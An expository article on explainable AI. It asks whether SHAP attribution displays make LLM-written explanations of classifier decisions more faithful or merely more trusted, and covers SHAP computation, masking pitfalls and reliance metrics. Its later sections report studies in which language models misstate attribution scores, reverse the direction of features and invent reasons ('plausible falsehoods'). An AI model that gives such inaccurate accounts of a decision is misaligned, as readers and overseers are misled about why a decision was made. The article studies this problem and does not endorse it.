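# Do Feature-Attribution Displays Make AI Explanations More Faithful, or Only More Trusted?

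## Generated explanations, attribution scores and what faithfulness means

Explainable AI research tries to show people why a system produced its output. For systems that work on text, two kinds of explanation are common. A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it raised or lowered the model's output. An attribution display presents these scores as coloured words, a bar chart or a list of numbers. A generated explanation is free text that a language model writes to justify an output, either its own or another model's. Some designers now show both together, hoping the scores will keep the text faithful to what the model did, but the scores may only make the text easier to believe.

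Suppose a social media moderator opens a flagged post that reads, "Send the immigrants back before they wreck this town too." The label above it reads "hateful, 93%", and the explanation below it reads, "The post demands the removal of a whole group of people. It also blames that group for damage to the town." In the post, "immigrants" is deep red, with a score of +0.41, while "wreck" (+0.06) and "back" (+0.03) are faintly pink.

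Although the post is imaginary, the screen is realistic. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying* (Ajayi, Kachweka and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype called the Social Media Screener. It shows a label with a confidence figure, influential words in red, a short text that a language model writes from the scores, and a panel where the moderator chooses what to do. *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026) combined much the same parts for hate speech. The label came from BERT, a language model that researchers often retrain as a classifier, and the text came from GPT.

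The classifier produces the label, a claim about the post that can be right or wrong under the platform's rules. The 93% is the probability the classifier assigns to that label, and it doesn't indicate whether the explanation underneath is good.

The colours are meant to show how each word affected the classifier's output. Software produces them by repeatedly running the classifier on versions of the post with some words masked, then dividing the output among the words. SHAP, the best-known family of such methods, divides it using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. A score of +0.41 on "immigrants" means that the word pushed this classifier towards "hateful", not that the word itself is hateful.

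The two sentences are harder to place. A language model wrote them, and that model did not make the decision. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes this arrangement as predict-then-explain. In simplified notation it has two steps:

$$\hat{y} = f(x), \qquad z = g(x, \hat{y})$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $g$ the language model that writes, $x$ the post, $\hat{y}$ the label and $z$ the explanation. The language model receives only the post and the label, with no information about how the classifier got from one to the other. Anyone who reads English could write a decent justification from those two. So the explanation may be true of the post and still be a guess about how the classifier reached the label.

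When a large language model (LLM) labels the post and then justifies its own label, researchers call the justification a self-explanation. Using one model for both jobs does not obviously help. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an LLM has no access to the internal process behind its outputs, so its account of them is unlikely to be real introspection. Adding scores to such a system raises a further problem if they come from another model, such as a separate BERT classifier, because the display then describes a model that had no part in the decision. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared LLM explanations with influential words from simple linear classifiers and called the overlap alignment with outside evidence rather than faithfulness to the LLM.

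### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible the explanation seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on separating the two when many papers were evaluating one and calling it the other. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, applied the distinction to LLM self-explanations. They argued that LLM training favours plausibility, and that demand for friendly interfaces may increase plausibility while reducing faithfulness.

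Suppose the moderator's classifier has learned to give a high score to any post that contains the word "immigrants".

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes such a habit in OpenAI's moderation service, where identity words such as "gay" push the system towards flagging harmless text. If a classifier has this habit, the two sentences on the screen are plausible but unfaithful. The explanation "flagged because it contains the word 'immigrants'" would be faithful, but most people would find it a poor reason for calling anything hateful.

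The model also flags the next post, "The immigrants who opened the bakery are lovely." A moderator could have predicted this from the blunt note, but not from the two sentences. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its definition on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, a benefit called simulatability.

Whether the label is correct is also a separate question. The first post arguably deserved its label, though the classifier reached it for bad reasons. The blunt note on the bakery post faithfully explains a mistake, which is probably the most useful kind of explanation a moderator can get.

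The definition leaves some questions open. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's "true reasoning process", which nobody can observe directly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, refer instead to the model's behaviour on a particular input, which people can at least probe. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compares the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. Shanklin and colleagues think the general requirement leaves such choices open, and they show that reasonable measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking whether it is faithful enough for a given use.

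### Three quantities under one name

Papers use "faithfulness" for at least three quantities, and each has a different supplier.

Researchers test faithfulness itself by observing the model's behavior, without relying on human opinions about the post. They change the words that the explanation cites, run the classifier again and measure how much the output changes. If deleting "immigrants" lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.35, the output depended heavily on that word.

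A human rationale is the set of words annotators marked as their reasons for a label. Aziz uses the rationales in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, to define what the thesis calls "ground-truth faithfulness". Rationale alignment is a better name for this overlap between the annotators' words and the words an explanation points to. The overlap would track faithfulness if the classifier relied on the same words as the annotators, but whether it does is what an explanation is supposed to reveal. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using human labels to judge faithfulness because the labels bring in people's ideas of what the model *should* do. Sun treats agreement with human highlights as a stand-in for plausibility. Even that use is shaky for hate speech because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, annotators with different backgrounds and values can give different labels and different reasons.

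Perceived faithfulness is a reader's rating of how faithful an explanation seems. Aziz collected these ratings on a five-point scale, along with ratings of plausibility and trustworthiness. They are good evidence of what readers believe but weak evidence about the classifier. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could judge an explanation against the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

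The imaginary post shows how far the quantities can diverge. Assume that the annotators marked "send", "back" and "wreck".

| Quantity | Supplier | "It demands the removal of a group" | "It contains the word 'immigrants'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The classifier's output on altered posts | Low | High |
| Rationale alignment | Words that annotators marked | High | Low |
| Perceived faithfulness | Readers' ratings | Probably high | Hard to guess |

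### Trust, confidence and reliance

Believing an explanation is different from acting on the system's advice. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, take their definition of trust from the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction. Researchers should therefore measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing decisions, but they don't always. Scharowski and colleagues cite two experiments that both set out to measure trust, one by counting how often people followed the machine's prediction and the other with a survey scale.

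People can easily rely on a system more or less than their ratings of it would suggest. A moderator with four hundred posts in the queue may accept labels from a system they rate poorly. Another may rate the system highly but still overrule it when a mistake would have serious consequences.

Confidence is different from both. In studies of AI advice, it usually means how sure people are of their own answers, which is the subject of *Are You Really Sure?* (2024). This is separate from the classifier's 93%. A moderator who was already going to remove the post may feel more confident after seeing the red words, even though the decision stays the same.

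Appropriate reliance means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as a common definition but notes that the term has no settled definition in the literature. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a stricter version from Max Schemmer and colleagues, which requires people to distinguish right advice from wrong and act on the difference. A moderator who approves every label from a classifier that is 90% accurate will be right 90% of the time without distinguishing the correct labels from the incorrect ones.

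Measuring the stricter version takes a record of what people thought before they saw the advice. If the moderator already considered the post hateful, agreement with the label reveals nothing about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes in setting out Schemmer's scheme. That leaves the cases where the first judgement and the advice conflict:

| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
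|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with right advice in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person keeps their own answer. Suppose a moderator initially disagrees with the AI on 60 posts, and the AI is right on 40 of them. The moderator switches on 30 of those 40 and holds firm on 8 of the other 20, so the rates are 0.75 and 0.40. A new display then makes the moderator more deferential, so they switch on 36 of the 40 and hold firm on only 4 of the 20, which changes the rates to 0.90 and 0.20. Correct decisions rise from 38 to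 40, so the display looks like a modest success even though the moderator has become worse at spotting bad advice.

An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the coloured content words more convincing, so they would follow the model's advice more often when it was right and do better at their task, even though the colours would not show what the model relied on.

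### What adding a display could change

With these terms in place, the effect of adding scores to a written explanation becomes three separate questions.

In a system like the Social Media Screener, the language model receives the scores before it writes, so the two sentences could become more like the blunt note about "immigrants", or they could stay much as they were. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that an LLM putting attribution scores into words may read too much into them, leave some out or invent causes. The scores cannot make the text more faithful if a designer only prints them beside it after it is finished.

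The colours in the display are also an explanation. A moderator who notices that "immigrants" far outweighs "wreck" has learned something that the prose left out, but only if the scores are accurate. *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026) treats SHAP scores as information derived from the model, not as a direct picture of its reasoning. Their accuracy needs to be checked against the classifier, however readers respond to them.

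A trust cue is a feature of a display that raises trust by its presence or look, whether or not its content deserves that trust. Coloured words with decimals attached could well be one. A researcher could test this by moving the deep red from "immigrants" to "before" and "too" and asking moderators how much they trust the explanation. If they trust it just as much, the numbers themselves made no difference to their trust.

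## How SHAP scores for words are computed

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods of explaining model outputs shared one form, and that only Shapley's rule gave scores of that form with certain desirable properties. They called these scores SHAP values. For a text classifier, the words are the members of the group, the classifier's output is what they earn, and masking some words shows what a smaller group would earn.

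The score for word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all the words in the post, $S$ is any set of those words that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are visible. The square bracket is the rise in the output when word $i$ joins them. The fraction weights that rise by the probability that exactly the words in $S$ would come before $i$ if the software revealed the words one at a time in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average rise when word $i$ appears, over every possible order.

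Take the post "Martians are pests". Suppose a classifier gives it a hate score of 0.90, and gives 0.10 when all three words are masked, 0.50 when only "pests" is visible and 0.20 when only "Martians" is visible. The word "are" never makes a difference. The calculation for "pests" then has four lines:

| Words already visible | Weight | Output before | Output after adding "pests" | Rise | Weight × rise |
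|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/6 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.133 |
| "Martians" | 1/6 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.117 |
| "are" | 1/6 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.067 |
| "Martians", "are" | 2/6 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.233 |

The last column adds up to 0.55. "Martians" comes before "pests" in half of the orders, where it adds 0.10, and after it in the other half, where it adds 0.40, so its score is 0.25. "Are" scores 0.

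The three scores sum to 0.80, which is the full output minus the baseline, 0.90 − 0.10. The scores always sum to this difference because the rises in each order add up to it, and averaging over orders keeps the total the same. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and game theorists call it efficiency. Another property, consistency, means that if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score cannot fall.

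The proof that SHAP scores are unique assumes that the values of $v(S)$ are already fixed. It shows how to divide 0.80 among the words once someone has chosen what the classifier receives when "Martians" is missing, and there is more than one way to make that choice.

### What the designer chooses

When a word is hidden from a classifier, something has to take its place. The SHAP library's text-masking tool inserts the language model's own mask token, or "…" if the model has none, and it can replace several consecutive hidden words with a single mask. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the model's average output over the values that the missing features might take. The masking tool uses the output for one masked text instead of an average, so "[MASK] are pests" stands in for every version of the post with a different subject.

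Suppose the designer switches from the mask token to "…", and the classifier scores "… pests" at 0.70 instead of 0.50 because it resembles an insult with the target left out. "Pests" now contributes 0.60 when added before "Martians" and 0.70 when added after, for an average score of 0.65. The score for "Martians" drops to 0.15. The classifier and the post haven't changed, and the scores still sum to 0.80, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal the difference.

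The baseline is the output with everything masked, and it may not be neutral. SHAP's *text plot*, a demonstration on film reviews, shows a base value of −2.17 in log-odds for one review, which means the classifier gives the blank version about a 10% chance of being positive. For another review, the base value is −0.72, or about 33%. The baseline affects the word scores. If the blank version of the Martians post scored 0.30 rather than 0.10, "pests" would get 0.45 and "Martians" 0.15. Some software hides the baseline. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, from a separate library called shapiq, shifts the scale so that the empty text scores 0. This doesn't change the word scores, because they are based on differences between outputs, but readers can no longer see whether the original baseline was neutral.

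Designers also choose which units of text to score. Language models split text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes adding up the fragments' SHAP scores to get a score for each word. Scoring fragments separately can produce nonsense. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that classify records, points out that hiding the "5" in "Age: 50" can leave "Age: 0", so it hides the whole field at once. Scoring whole sentences takes even less computation than scoring words. *TokenShapley* (2025) notes that ContextCite, a method that fits a simple linear model to trace answers back to their sources, works mainly with sentences because scoring tokens would take too much computation. But a sentence score would not show a moderator which words mattered in "Send the immigrants back before they wreck this town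 too".

The number of maskings needed to compute exact Shapley values doubles with each extra word, according to SHAP's *Exact explainer*. Three words need eight maskings, and forty words need about a trillion. Software can instead sample some of the subsets or use Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method of estimating all the scores together with a weighted regression. The SHAP library's partition explainer arranges the words in a hierarchy and divides the output among groups, then within groups. It produces Owen values, which are related to Shapley values, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of words.

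Approximations can lose the properties that made Shapley values attractive. *TabSHAP* samples non-empty subsets and subtracts the average result without a feature from the average result with it. That rule, applied to all seven non-empty subsets of the Martians post, gives "pests" 0.53, "Martians" 0.18 and "are" −0.11. A reader would see "are" in blue and conclude that it made the post less hateful, although a three-word post exaggerates the problem.

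In the last step, SHAP's text plot colours the text by score, with red for text that raises the output and blue for text that lowers it. The plot merges words with strong joint effects into chunks, and any stretch the explainer never split also appears as one unit. One chunk in the demonstration is 82 tokens long and has a single score of 1.306. In a different review, the word "But" has the highest score, 2.49, ahead of "lovable" and "impressive". The documentation recommends reading quantities from the bar above the text, since the colours convey much less numerical information.

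The procedure in the guardrail paper also turns each score into a yes or no, using a cut-off tuned to match a set of labelled words as closely as possible. A cut-off of 0.30 would highlight only "pests" in the Martians post, while a cut-off of 0.20 would also highlight "Martians".

### Why exact scores can still mislead

If the designer makes sensible choices and runs the classifier on every subset of words, the scores exactly summarize how the classifier responds to masked text, which may differ from how it treats real posts.

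A classifier trained on whole sentences may never have seen one with words missing. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the usual replacements, such as zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks, are unlike the model's training data. The measured effect then reflects how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) agrees about zeros and averages but holds that a mask token avoids the problem. That seems too optimistic as a general rule. BERT was pretrained to fill in masked words, so the token is at least familiar to it, but a BERT classifier later trained on complete posts has not learned to classify masked ones. A model that never encountered the token in training has not learned to treat it as a missing word. Madsen and colleagues' remedy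 is to train with masks from the start, as they did with Steerling-8B. A platform that already has a classifier could retrain it on partly masked posts, with weaker guarantees.

SHAP scores also hide interactions between words. In the Martians post, "pests" adds 0.40 to a blank text and "Martians" adds 0.10, for 0.50 of the total 0.80. The remaining 0.30 appears only when both words are visible, presumably because calling a group pests raises the score. Shapley's rule splits that 0.30 equally, so "pests" gets 0.40 + 0.15 and "Martians" gets 0.10 + 0.15. Now consider a second classifier that gives 0.65 to "pests" alone and 0.35 to "Martians" alone, with the same 0.10 for the blank text and 0.90 for the full post. Its words don't interact, but its SHAP scores are also 0.55 and 0.25. If a platform removes anything above 0.60, the second classifier flags "pests" by itself and the first doesn't,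 but a moderator can't tell this from the colours because the two displays are identical.

When words tend to occur together, SHAP can give credit to a word the classifier ignores, depending on how a missing word is defined. For example, a classifier might ignore "Martians" and give 0.90 to any post containing "pests" and 0.10 to any other. Suppose a quarter of all posts contain "pests", but three-quarters of the posts that mention Martians do. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, which uses the expected output given the visible words, the value is 0.30 with nothing visible, 0.70 with only "Martians" visible and 0.90 whenever "pests" is visible. In a post containing both words, "Martians" therefore gets a score of 0.20. Masking would correctly give it 0 if the classifier handles masks sensibly, but masking treats the words as independent and tests combinations that hardly ever occur. The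 partition explainer partly avoids this problem. If its hierarchy groups the correlated words, the group's total score doesn't depend on the classifier's output when only some of its words are masked, though the division of that total among the words still does.

Some researchers are more positive. *Shapley in Context* (2026) finds that Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy axioms drawn from domain knowledge about financial text. It calls them a reliable tool for language models, though the computation they require is a notable limitation. *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (Zhou, Adel and colleagues, 2024) found that sampled Shapley values beat attention and Integrated Gradients on both plausibility and faithfulness. Its faithfulness test masked the top-scoring words and measured how far performance fell. Shapley values ought to do well on that test because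 they are also computed by masking words, and the test has the same difficulty with unfamiliar input.

### SHAP and activation patching

A fairer check would compare SHAP with a method that doesn't rely on masked text. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) made this comparison in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, using a two-billion-parameter chat model from Gemma 2, Google's 2024 family of open models. The model is very small by current standards, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

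The task was to identify statements that defy common sense. Each illogical statement had a logical counterpart that differed by only a few words, such as "he poured gravel on his cereal" and "he poured milk on his cereal". The researchers kept only the pairs in which the model got both statements right. They then counted how often each method gave the changed words a higher average score than the rest of the statement.

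The rival method, activation patching, runs the model on the original statement and stores its internal states. It then runs the model on the altered statement, replaces the state at one word position and layer with the stored one, and measures how much the original answer's probability recovers. Repeating this for every position and layer shows where the information that changed the answer is located.

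In the counterfactual versions, SHAP ranked the changed words higher in only 12% of cases. Among cases where it had also ranked them higher in the original, the figure was 50%. Activation patching ranked them highest in nearly 95% of cases across both versions. Yeo and colleagues attribute SHAP's results to its use of word combinations that the model is unlikely to have seen. They accept that changed words need not always score highest, but consider it a bad sign when a method favours those words in the original and stops favouring them when the answer changes.

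The striking 12% figure came from an uneven comparison. Patching compared the two statements directly, and they differed only in the words it was supposed to find. SHAP compared each statement with a masked version of itself, so every word could matter. The correct explanation of why the model treats "gravel" differently from "milk" can differ from the correct explanation of why it treats a sentence differently from a masked one. *reward-lens* (2026) reports a similar disagreement inside reward models, which score the quality of AI answers. A different attribution method favoured late layers and patching favoured early ones, because attribution measured what a component contributed to the score and patching measured whether the score depended on it. The Gemma result is therefore good evidence that SHAP can miss the words that separate two similar inputs, but weaker evidence that it misdescribes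 either input alone.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested CC-SHAP, which rates an explanation by comparing the SHAP scores behind a model's answer with those behind its explanation. They edited models' knowledge so that two versions would give the same answer for different, known reasons, then checked whether CC-SHAP gave a higher score to the explanation that belonged to the version being tested. Guessing would be right half the time, for a result of 0.5. For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP did better than the two other metrics they tried, but six of its eight results were between 0.46 and 0.56. Its best result, 0.898, came from the task where the edits had worked least well. The weak results could be due to the SHAP scores or to the way CC-SHAP compares them.

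Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied internal features of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, instead of words. They changed the features directly and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But SHAP scores had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured size of the effects, and no reliable relation to their direction. When the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, the attribution methods picked out the affected features well above chance (0.792, where 0.5 is chance). When they deleted the sentiment word, the figure was 0.520. Part of the mismatch between SHAP and the measured effects may come from the study's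 design, since SHAP was explaining a small classifier trained on GPT-2's features, while the effects were measured in GPT-2 itself. Even so, agreement between two attribution methods is weak evidence that either is faithful.

### When the model writes free text

Everything so far assumes a model that always returns the same single number for the same input. A large language model returns text, usually with some randomness, so the designer needs another way to define $v(S)$.

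The simplest approach is to avoid free text. Zhou and colleagues told the language model to reply with only the label and scored the label word. Another approach is to hold the answer fixed. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which concerns models that read both images and text, takes the model's answer to the full input and calculates how probable each token of that answer remains when parts of the input are hidden. It hides them by blocking the model's attention to them, without substituting other words, and produces a separate set of scores for every output token. This requires access to the model's probabilities. If a designer can only send prompts and read replies, SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* suggests using a text-similarity model as a stand-in.

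Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, also use similarity, and examine whether Shapley's guarantees still hold. They get the model's replies to the full prompt and to a prompt with some features missing, then convert both replies into vectors that represent meaning. The similarity between the vectors is the value of the subset of features that remain. A high score for a feature therefore means that the reply stays closer to the original when the feature is present. It doesn't mean that the feature pushed the model towards "hateful", and the score is only as reliable as the similarity model.

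When a model's replies vary randomly, SHAP scores may not add up to the output minus the baseline. The proof that they do relies on each intermediate value appearing once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so that the two cancel. If the software queries the model again each time, the two replies can differ and the values no longer cancel. Naudot and colleagues compare this version with three alternatives. The first stores the model's first reply for each subset of features and reuses it. The second calculates Shapley values inside a small window that slides along the input, while everything outside the window stays visible. The third, leave-one-out, removes one feature at a time from the full input.

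| Method | Scores sum correctly | Equal contributors get equal scores | Irrelevant features get 0 | Approximate model calls | With 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh replies | No | Yes | Yes | $2^n n$ | 10,240 |
| Shapley, stored replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | $2^n$ | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of $w$ features | No | No | Yes | $2^w(n-w+1)$ | 64 if $w=3$ |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | $n+1$ | 11 |

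The "yes" entries for fresh replies assume that adding a feature leaves every observed value unchanged, or that two features have identical observed effects. Naudot and colleagues don't claim that either condition is likely in practice. If a model ignores "are" but words its replies a little differently each time, "are" will probably still get a small score.

In the Martians post, the methods that need less computation count the two words' shared effect twice. A two-word window never contains both "Martians" and "pests", so each word gets full credit for the 0.30 that depends on both. Their scores are 0.40 and 0.70, which sum to 1.10 instead of 0.80. Leave-one-out gives the same scores here.

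Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-4.1-mini by giving it lists of symptoms and asking for the likely disease, with each symptom as a feature. They measured how similar each method's scores were to the fresh-reply Shapley scores. As the number of symptoms varied, this similarity fluctuated least for stored replies, more for a window of three, and most for leave-one-out. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for both full Shapley versions and roughly linearly for the other two methods. The experiment used Shapley scores as the reference, so it tested how well the shortcuts approximate SHAP, but not whether SHAP describes the model.

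Storing replies restores every property in the table and cuts computation tenfold for ten features, but the scores then explain only one fixed set of replies. Naudot and colleagues warn that this may lead users to think the model is less random than it is. Asking several times per subset and averaging gives steadier scores but multiplies the computation, and the sum still won't be exact if the software draws new replies each time a subset comes up. Naudot and colleagues expect the added computation to be a bigger problem for reasoning models, which generate long internal working before each reply.

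## Ways of combining attribution scores with a written explanation

A designer can combine attribution scores with a written explanation in four ways. The designer can display the scores beside text that a model has already written, include them in the prompt of the model that will write the text, or use a template to turn them into sentences. The designer can also use the scores to train or steer the writing model, in which case the reader may never see them.

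| Arrangement | What the writer works from | What the reader gets | Can the text become more faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores beside finished text | The post and the label | Text and scores | No |
| Scores in the prompt | The post, the label and the scores | Text, often with the scores | Yes, if the writer reports them correctly |
| Template or rewriter | The scores, or sentences made from them | Text, often with the scores | Yes, as far as the scores are accurate |
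| Training or steering | The post and the label, while the scores act on the model itself | Text | Possibly, but only a separate test can tell |

### Scores beside finished text

On the moderator's screen, the language model writes the explanation $z$ from the post and the label, while SHAP computes the scores $\phi$ from the classifier and the post:

$$z = g(x, \hat{y}), \qquad \phi = \mathrm{SHAP}(f, x)$$

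The scores don't appear in the first equation, so the two sentences would stay the same if the designer removed or shuffled the colours. Faithfulness depends on the text and the classifier, and a display changes neither, so adding one doesn't affect how faithful the text is. A study might still find that readers rate the text as more faithful once the colours appear, but it would have measured a change in how readers judge the text.

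Accurate scores can still make the screen as a whole more informative, but the moderator would learn just as much from the scores alone.

A good reply to this argument is that readers can use the scores to check the text. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes a case where this could work. In its credit data, having no checking account pushed the model towards approving a loan, but some language models generated explanations in which it counted against the applicant. A bar chart of the scores beside that claim would show the opposite. The claim would still be false, but an applicant who noticed the mismatch could disregard it.

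Attribution scores can be used to check a written explanation only if the explanation makes a claim that the scores can contradict. The classifier reacts to the word "immigrants" wherever it occurs, but its explanation is "The post demands the removal of a whole group of people", which mentions no particular word or weight. A moderator who sees "immigrants" in red will probably take it to be the group in that sentence, so the colours seem to confirm the explanation and the mismatch isn't visible on the screen.

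Readers also have to notice when the written explanation is wrong. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues asked 9 experts and 11 laypeople to compare template answers with answers from OpenAI's GPT in conversations about credit and diabetes predictions. When the answers concerned SHAP scores, experts rated the factual correctness of the GPT text at 2.35 out of 5 and the template at 4.55. Laypeople rated them at 3.29 and 3.91, a difference that could be due to chance, and still preferred the GPT text. This suggests that laypeople, for whom friendly explanations are meant, are less likely than experts to catch the errors in them. However, only five conversations dealt with SHAP, and a technical fault kept some participants from seeing the graph of the scores.

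### One model's scores and another model's reasons

A mismatch between text and scores only counts against the text if both are about the same model. The scores should therefore come from the model that produced the label, whether that is a separate classifier or the language model writing the explanation. Computing a language model's own scores takes a lot of computation. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, needed about 440 calls to explain one record with 21 features, even with a sampling method that reduces the number of calls. Borrowing scores from a small classifier that gives the same label would be much easier, but those scores would be about a different model.

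The borrowed scores would provide very little information about the language model. A Shapley value depends on a model's output for every subset of the words, and two models that agree on a post are only known to match on one of those outputs, or one of eight for "Martians are pests". If they also agree on the fully masked post, their scores have the same sum, 0.80, but that total could come entirely from "pests" in one model and entirely from "Martians" in the other.

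AlMarri and colleagues measured how often this happens in practice. They gave financial records to four open language models with three to nine billion parameters, trained LightGBM, a widely used decision-tree method, on the same tasks, and computed SHAP values for both. On average, a feature pushed the language model's prediction and LightGBM's in the same direction 55% of the time for bankruptcy, 60% for loan repayment and 58% for the expiry of professional licences, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The two also ranked the features very differently, with average rank correlations of 0.04, 0.15 and −0.19 for the three tasks.

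The language models did poorly on these tasks, and two did worse than chance on licences. Stronger language models might resemble LightGBM more, but a designer would have to compute the language model's own scores to find out, and would then have no reason to borrow LightGBM's.

### Scores in the writer's prompt

Putting the scores in the prompt changes the first equation to $z = g(x, \hat{y}, \phi)$. The writer now has information about how the classifier behaved, so the text can become more faithful, depending on how well the writer reports the scores.

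When a classifier works on tables of named features, researchers can automatically check whether a written explanation matches the attribution scores. *How good is my story?* (2024) uses a language model to extract each feature's sign (the direction of its effect), importance rank and value from the text. A program then compares these with the SHAP table. To test the check, the researchers shuffled the SHAP values among the features before a model wrote the text, and the check flagged every resulting narrative. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives written by people, and seven of those eight contained real mistakes or wording too vague to determine the sign or rank.

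Papers in this area measure faithfulness by how well the written explanation matches the SHAP table. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, note that this measure assumes the table is fully faithful to the prediction model. That is a large assumption, given how SHAP treats masked inputs and interactions. The check can detect that the writer misreported the scores, but not whether the scores were right.

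Van den Bulck and colleagues ran the check on five language models in November 2026. They trained random forest classifiers for four unwelcome decisions: refusing credit, denying a promotion, assigning remedial classes and rejecting a law school applicant. For 100 people in each group, they put each person's data, the averages for accepted people and the three largest SHAP values into a prompt. The table gives the share of features that each model reported wrongly.

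| Writer | Wrong sign | Wrong rank | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.4% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| Mistral Large | 10.3% | 19.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 23.8% | 27.2% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.8% | 27.5% | 4.5% |

These rates are per feature, and each explanation covers three features. If the errors were independent, at Mistral Large's rate of 10.3%, more than a quarter of its explanations would contain at least one reversed reason.

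The errors are systematic, though. In 86% of the sign errors, the writer presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the promotion data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. More of the women had that amount of experience, so it got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men.

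This pattern matters more than the averages because a writer that corrects odd-looking scores makes its mistakes where the classifier's reasons are surprising, which is where a reader most needs the explanation. Given a score of +0.41 on "immigrants", for example, such a writer might well go back to explaining that the post demands a group's removal. The stronger models mostly avoided this mistake. In the credit data, three features sounded bad but helped the applicant. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80 to 94% of the time.

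Some of the language models also invented reasons. The school scenario assigned remedial classes to anyone with a predicted risk of failing above 10%, so a student could be assigned to them even with every major feature in their favour, as a third of the students in the sample were. Both Mistral models then presented strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that their record showed past challenges. GPT-4o mini told employees with outside job offers that they had received few. Three of the models cited students' health, although the prompt stated that the classifier had not used it. The prompt was partly responsible for the invented reasons, because it asked the language model to justify a decision and supplied three facts that supported the opposite decision.

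Van den Bulck and colleagues expect these errors to shrink as models improve, and their table supports this. But they used one prompt design and short lists of named features. A forty-word post gives the writer many more scores to misread, and readers can't use common sense to check which way a word like "back" pushes the prediction.

### Templates and rewriters

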